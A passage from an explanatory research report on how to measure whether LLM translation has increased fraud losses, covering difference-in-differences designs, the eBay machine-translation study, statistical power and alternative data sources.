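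| Phishing emails | 42% more reports | A kit used by Chinese speakers, then a new way to profit from brokerage accounts | Whether LLMs wrote the templates |
| Fake police calls | at least ¥50 billion (estimate) | Recruited Japanese callers | Why cases doubled in 2025 |
| Fake technical support | about ¥0.4 billion | AI-translated pop-ups and callers with poor Japanese | Whether older software would have been enough |
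| Other special fraud | up to ¥20 billion | None | Who made the calls |
| Investment and romance fraud | about ¥56 billion | None, though LLM translation is plausible | Who wrote the messages, and with what tools |

There is direct evidence for AI translation in the smallest row of the table, but almost no published evidence on language in the row where it could matter most, investment and romance fraud. If LLMs raised the takings from this fraud by a fifth over what older software would have brought in, better fluency added about ¥31 billion in 2025. If the gangs mostly used Japanese speakers, it added close to nothing.

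The police could narrow this range, because many victims still have the chats on their phones. They could grade a few hundred conversations from 2021 and 2025 using the blind method suggested earlier for scam messages. If most of the 2021 chats were clumsy and most of the 2025 chats were fluent, investigators could check how many of the fluent ones came from gangs with Japanese members.

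## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

Fraud rose in Iceland, Estonia and Japan as translation improved, but gangs also hired native speakers, bought phishing kits and benefited from freer or faster payments. To estimate how much, if any, of the rise came from AI's fluency, researchers need to compare countries and kinds of fraud that AI's language skill affected to different degrees. Economists have already made such comparisons for legitimate trade.

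### Comparing changes

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group exposed to a cause with the change in a less exposed group. Suppose losses to fraud by message rise by 50% in a country whose language has few speakers and by 30% in an English-speaking one. Dividing 1.5 by 1.3 gives 1.15, so losses in the first country are about 15% higher than if they had grown at the same rate as in the second. This comparison removes the effect of causes that both countries share, such as software that answers replies in any language at low cost.

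It doesn't remove causes that affect only one country, such as lax bank security. A third comparison can help, using a fraud that needs no language. For example, someone who pays with a stolen card number doesn't have to write to the cardholder. The figures below are invented.

| | Change in small-language country | Change in English-speaking country | First divided by second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
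| Fraud by message | ×1.50 | ×1.30 | 1.15 |
| Use of stolen cards | ×1.20 | ×1.10 | 1.09 |

Card fraud also grew 9% faster in the small-language country, and language can't be the reason. Dividing 1.15 by 1.09 gives about 1.06, so language could account for a rise of only 6%, not 15%. The card figures would have to exclude numbers obtained by phishing, which does depend on language, but could include cards stolen from wallets and numbers taken from hacked shops.

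With many countries, fraud types and periods, the same comparison becomes a regression:

log L(c,f,t) = β × E(c,f,t) + A(c,f) + B(c,t) + D(f,t) + e(c,f,t)

- L(c,f,t) is the money lost in country c to fraud type f in period t. Its natural logarithm turns equal percentage changes into equal differences.
- E(c,f,t) is exposure, meaning how much AI has improved on earlier tools in that country's language for that type of fraud. It is zero before LLMs and always zero for stolen cards.
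- β is the effect of one unit of exposure on log losses, which is what researchers want to estimate.
- A(c,f) covers lasting differences, such as Finland always having more of one fraud than Ireland.
- B(c,t) covers anything that changes all fraud in one country in one period.
- D(f,t) covers anything that changes one type of fraud in every country.
- e(c,f,t) is whatever remains.

The estimate can also be used to calculate g, the unmeasured factor by which AI multiplied takings in the Estonian calculation. The formula is g = exp(β × E), where E is exposure, and the uplift is again L × (1 − 1/g), where L is losses. If β were 0.4 and exposure were 0.5, g would be 1.22, and €1.8 million of €10 million in losses would be fluency uplift.

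English also needs an exposure score, because a fraudster who knows no English can use an LLM to write to Americans. If researchers set exposure to zero for English-speaking countries, they would miss this part of the uplift.

### How to measure exposure

Native speakers could supply the score by grading messages blind, as suggested earlier. Exposure would be the share of LLM messages they accept as natural, minus the share they accept from 2022 translation software. If they accepted 95% of the LLM's Icelandic delivery notices and 85% of the older software's, exposure would be 0.10. If they accepted 80% of the LLM's month-long chats and 20% of the older software's, it would be 0.60. The same language can therefore have low exposure for phishing and high exposure for romance baiting.

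Automatic scores are cheaper but less suitable. The best known, BLEU, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human translation. The online appendix to the published eBay study, *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), points out that BLEU scores can't be compared across language pairs. A five-point gain in Finnish may therefore mean something different from a five-point gain in Japanese.

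The older translation software is also hard to test now, because online services replace their models. Researchers would need translations saved at the time, or a model they can still download, such as Meta's NLLB-200 from July 2022.

For short emails, the difference between generative AI and ordinary translation apps may be small, even in less common languages. The BEC groups described by BetaNews were already writing in Estonian and Danish, apparently with such apps. In Splunk's *Old School vs. New School*, a test of phishing emails involving translation tools and generative AI, readers told its two types of email apart only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. But the test used only 100 surveys, and emails that readers can't tell apart may still differ slightly in how many people they deceive.

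For countries with several languages, researchers should average the languages' exposure scores, weighted by the number of speakers. They should also finalize the scores before they look at fraud losses. Otherwise they could adjust the scores until the countries with the most fraud also had the highest exposure.

### What happened when eBay improved its Spanish

In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The new system began translating their searches into English in May and the titles of American listings into Spanish in July. Three linguists judged translations of the 500 most common searches, and a majority accepted 91.4% of eBay's translations, compared with 84.4% of Bing's.

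Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared American eBay sales to Spanish-speaking countries with those to the rest of the world, in the six months before and after eBay introduced machine translation. The quantity sold to the Spanish-speaking countries rose by 17.5% relative to the others. The value of those sales rose by less, 13.1%, because average prices fell slightly.

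Several features make this credible. eBay set the date of the change, and buyers and sellers didn't have to learn or install anything. eBay also recorded every sale the same way before and after. Sales to the two groups of countries had moved together for a year before the change, so it is reasonable to assume they would have kept doing so without it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations. If eBay had advertised more in Latin America, more people there should have registered, but registrations grew no faster than elsewhere. If American sellers had merely diverted goods from eBay buyers in other countries to those in Latin America, comparing the two groups would have exaggerated the effect. The economists therefore compared the eBay sales with all American exports to the same Latin American countries. eBay accounted for only 1.38% of American exports in the relevant categories,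 too little to distort that comparison much. The estimated rise in value was still 11.8%.

The effect was also larger where translation should matter more. Sales of clothing, antiques and other items that need a detailed description rose more than sales of standard products such as phones. Inexperienced buyers, who are less likely to know English or use other translation tools, increased their purchases more than experienced ones. An advertising campaign or a change in the exchange rate would probably not produce this pattern.

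The published version relied mainly on a comparison within countries, between listings with short and long titles. MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports that sales rose by 1.06% for each additional word in a listing's title and by 10.9% overall. The published version moved the comparison between countries to the appendix, partly because some countries in the comparison groups had also received better translation. The earlier estimate of 17.5% also covered translated searches, so the drop to 10.9% doesn't mean it was wrong. But the drop shows how much an estimate can depend on the comparison, even with excellent data.

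The study measured an improvement over existing translation software, which is also the right baseline for judging how LLMs affect fraud. A gain of only seven percentage points in acceptable translations had a substantial effect on sales. This suggests that fraudsters may also benefit when an LLM polishes an already readable message.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to fraud, though. Part of it came from better translation helping buyers find what they wanted, whereas most fraudsters approach their victims. Brynjolfsson also warned against generalising, because eBay needed few other changes to benefit from better translation. A gang entering a new country may need money mules and local knowledge as well.

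### Finding an equivalent event for fraud

ChatGPT's release is a much weaker natural experiment than eBay's change because it brought better text in many languages at once, and each gang decided when to start using it. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) nevertheless uses the release date in an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and tests whether later figures depart from it.

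The study found that weekly reports to AbuseIPDB, a site for reporting internet addresses involved in malicious activity, jumped by 1.12 million, about 24% above the earlier trend. Weekly reports to Chainabuse, a site for reporting cryptocurrency scams, jumped by 722, or about 76%, and then grew faster than before.

The timing is a reason for doubt, because fraudsters would have had to adopt ChatGPT almost immediately to cause a jump of 76% at its release. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had also collapsed earlier that month, which probably gave scammers a new pretext and made people more alert to fraud. Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin in the second analysis, but that doesn't remove the collapse's other effects. They had no comparison group and didn't look at language. If language skill had caused the jump in scam reports, the jump should have been larger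 for scams in Korean or Finnish than for scams in English.

Live speech translation could provide a better event to study. Google Meet's version went from five languages to more than 70 in 2026, so researchers could compare phone fraud in the added languages with phone fraud in languages Google left out. Google didn't choose the languages at random, and gangs may use other software. Still, a rise that began soon after the change and only in the added languages would be hard to explain without AI.

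AI companies could also study what happens when a gang loses access to their models. OpenAI says that the scam operations it banned in one year mainly used its models to work faster and on a larger scale, typically including for translation. Some of these operations probably worked from Cambodia and Nigeria and targeted people in several countries. If complaints about a banned gang fell in the languages its members didn't speak but not in the ones they did, language help was probably important. But if the gang switched to another company's model within a day, the study would find no effect even if language help was important.

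Fraud researchers could imitate eBay's comparison of titles too, by testing the earlier predictions about long conversations and supposed locals within one country.

### Other causes that could look like AI

The regression removes causes that affect all countries equally or all frauds in one country equally. It does not remove many of the causes in the earlier cases, because they affected some countries more than others and some frauds within a country more than others.

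| Other cause | How it could distort the estimate | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruited speakers | Fluent fraud grows because a gang hired people | Separate written fraud from calls, and look for recruitment in that language |
| Phishing kits | One kit multiplies messages in one language | Identify the kit and count campaigns instead of messages |
| Payment rules | Faster or freer transfers make one country more profitable | Compare with fraud that uses the same payment method but no language |
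| Bank blocking | Losses fall where banks improve, which hides a rise in fraud | Measure attempted fraud, and count repeated tries once |
| Reporting changes | Speakers of one language start to report more often | Estimate reporting rates from a survey, and compare reports with bank cases |
| Displacement | Fraud moves from the comparison countries to the exposed ones | Add up both groups, and check whether the comparison group fell below its earlier trend |
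| AI used by defenders | Filters improve more in English than in small languages | Run one unchanged filter over messages from every year |

Recruiting callers who speak the local language can distort the average even if it happens in only one country. Estonia's losses doubled in 2025, largely because of Estonian-speaking callers. If Estonia were one of ten exposed countries and the other nine followed the comparison group, the estimated effect of AI would be a 7% rise in losses. Repeating the estimate with each country left out in turn would reveal the distortion.

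Phishing kits can have an even larger effect on message counts, as the Chinese-language tool behind much of the phishing in Japan did. Counting campaigns instead of messages reduces the problem, but an LLM may have written a kit's templates. Researchers would need to know when the developers produced the templates and what tools they used.

To check whether a change in payment rules, rather than AI, caused a rise in scams, researchers could compare scams with thefts in which criminals break into accounts with malicious software and send the money abroad themselves. These criminals use the same payment method as scammers but don't need to persuade anyone. Stolen-card fraud would be a worse comparison. When Iceland lifted its limits on sending money abroad, bank transfers to foreign fraudsters became easier, but this probably made little difference to someone shopping with a stolen card.

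Displacement counts twice when researchers compare losses between two groups, because it raises losses in one and lowers them in the other. Suppose an English-speaking country and a non-English-speaking country each lose €50 million a year, and gangs then move €5 million of fraud from the first to the second. The ratio of the second country's losses to the first's would go from 1 to 1.22 (€55 million divided by €45 million), so researchers would report a 22% rise even though total losses hadn't changed.

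The effect of AI used by defenders is harder to separate out because it arrived at the same time as AI used by fraudsters. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three LLMs as filters in four languages. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English, but 17.1% in Chinese, 24.7% in Hindi and 30.6% in Bangla. GPT-4o's error rate varied less, from 10.0% in English to 14.1% in Chinese and Hindi.

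The models caught at least as large a share of phishing in the other languages as in English. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the false-alarm rates are more reliable than the detection rates. No company could use a filter that blocks three in ten genuine emails, so it would have to make the filter less strict in Bangla, which would let more phishing through. Fraud in such languages could then grow faster than in English because defenders' AI works less well in them, even if fraudsters' AI had no effect.

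Researchers could check for several of these threats at once by running the same regression on data from 2018 to 2021, as if LLMs had appeared in 2020. If the languages thought to be exposed already show extra growth in fraud, something other than LLMs was causing it.

### How many countries would be enough

Even a perfect comparison could fail because national losses vary so much. A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually want 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. For two equal groups of countries, the smallest difference in log losses that meets this standard is roughly

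(1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n),

where n is the number of countries in each group and s is the standard deviation of the change in log losses, a measure of how much that change varies between countries. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

With ten exposed countries, ten comparison countries and s = 0.5, the result is 0.63. Since exp(0.63) is about 1.87, researchers could reliably detect only a rise of 87% or more. A stricter formula for small samples raises this minimum to about 94%.

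| Countries in each group | Smallest detectable rise, s = 0.5 | Smallest detectable rise, s = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 87% | 37% |
| 20 | 56% | 25% |
| 50 | 32% | 15% |
| 118 | 20% | 10% |

A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for a comparison over several years. Between 2024 and 2025, the change in log losses had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia and the United Kingdom, using police figures for Latvia. A comparison of 2021 with 2025 covers four yearly changes, and if these are independent, the standard deviation doubles to 0.5. The evidence for this figure is weak because it comes from only five countries, which count fraud differently, but nothing suggests that the figure is far too high.

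Detecting a 20% rise would take about 118 countries in each group, but the European Union has only 27 members. The true effect on total losses could easily be smaller than 20%. If LLMs raised losses by a fifth in every type of Estonian fraud except scam calls, total losses in 2025 were about 12% higher than they would have been with older software. Detecting a rise of that size would take over 300 countries in each group, far more than exist.

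The third comparison can reduce precision, because card losses vary too. Suppose they vary as much as losses to fraud by message. If the two are unrelated, subtracting card losses raises s from 0.5 to 0.71, and the smallest detectable rise with ten countries in each group becomes 142%. The subtraction improves precision only if the correlation between the two is above 0.5, and at a correlation of 0.8 the smallest detectable rise falls to about 49%.

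National totals therefore can't settle the question. A study of 20 countries that found no significant effect would be consistent with either no increase or a 50% increase. Researchers need data on individual messages, bank cases or AI users, because a single country can supply thousands of these observations.

### Designs that finer data would allow

| Design | Outcome | Main advantage | Main weakness |
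| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly language shares around model releases | Attempts | Covers years before and after LLMs | Shows which language fraudsters chose, not why |
| Victims by first language within one country | Victims and losses | Same banks, police and payment rules | Gangs may move from one group to the other |
| Randomised phishing simulations | Clicks | Isolates the effect of the text | Covers neither long conversations nor actual losses |
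| Interviews with fraudsters | Tools and working methods | Can reveal what they did before AI | Depends on memory and on who agrees to talk |
| Job advertisements for speakers | Demand for language skills | Covers the human alternative to AI | Demand also rises when fraud grows |

To detect a rise from 40% to 42% in the monthly share of Iceland's phishing written in Icelandic, researchers would need about 9,500 independent messages from each month. Copies of the same email add little information, so researchers would need closer to 9,500 separate campaigns a month, and Iceland may not receive that many. A larger change would take far fewer campaigns to detect.

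Comparing victims by first language would work well in Estonia. Older translation software was probably better at Russian than at Estonian, so Estonian speakers should be more exposed to the improvement from LLMs. Suppose the police had 3,500 cases from a year before LLMs and 3,500 from a year after, with Russian speakers making up 30% of the victims in each. Researchers could then detect a rise as small as about 16% in cases among Estonian speakers relative to Russian speakers. If only half of the cases involved written fraud, the smallest rise they could detect would be about 23%.

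One small country's case files could thus be far more informative than the totals of 20 countries. But the calculation treats cases as independent, and one gang can produce many of them. It also uses the number of victims rather than the amount lost, because a single loss of over €1 million can distort an average. Researchers would have to exclude calls made by recruited Estonians and check whether fraud against Russian speakers fell. Most other countries would first have to record the language of the fraud in their complaint data.

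A randomised phishing simulation is the clearest way to measure the effect of the text itself. It would include a version written with 2022 translation software, which the experiment by Spero and colleagues lacked. If 24% of recipients clicked on that version and 29% clicked on the LLM's, about 1,200 people per version would be enough to detect the difference. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* had 7,700 participants, enough to test six versions with groups of that size.

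That experiment didn't vary the language, but it shows why a test of language would have to keep personal details identical in every version. Emails that an LLM had tailored to each person with information from the web got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. This was true whether people or LLMs had written the generic emails, which suggests that those two kinds were about equally effective. If personal details differed between versions, the effect of personalisation could easily hide the effect of better grammar.

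Of the designs considered here, only interviews let researchers ask fraudsters directly what they would have done without AI. Researchers could also ask when they began using an LLM, what they used before, and whether they then entered markets they had previously avoided. Gressel and colleagues found no non-users to serve as a comparison group, but researchers could instead compare compounds that adopted ChatGPT at different times. Interviewers should also ask which model people used, since *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* states that incident reports rarely specify it.

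Job advertisements would show whether gangs still pay extra for workers who speak the victims' language. If LLMs replace these workers in written fraud, the extra pay for German-speaking chat workers, for example, should fall while the extra pay for German-speaking callers stays about the same. The number of advertisements would be a less reliable measure, because a gang that earns more with AI might hire more people of every kind.

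*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) uses data that could have served a similar purpose: 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 on Dread, a dark web forum. Interest in generative AI was concentrated in sections where users share knowledge, such as those on hacking and fraud techniques. There was little interest in sections on forged documents, banks and money laundering. But the forum is in English, and the study excluded its jobs board because it serves the whole forum rather than just fraudsters. The results therefore show where on the forum people discuss AI, but not whether demand for speakers has changed.

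Researchers have carried out parts of these designs, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use difference-in-differences to estimate how AI's language skill affects fraud. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a different approach, using existing evidence and expert judgment to build Bayesian networks. These models link possible causes to outcomes and assign a probability to each link, which makes assumptions explicit and lets researchers update them as evidence arrives.

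The results can be no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate them. The paper says that generative AI has likely contributed to the global growth in BEC attempts by producing translations that suit the region and tone. It cites Proofpoint, whose best-known figures on the subject probably came from a small survey. A randomised comparison of an LLM with the translation software of 2022 would be a much better basis for estimating that probability.
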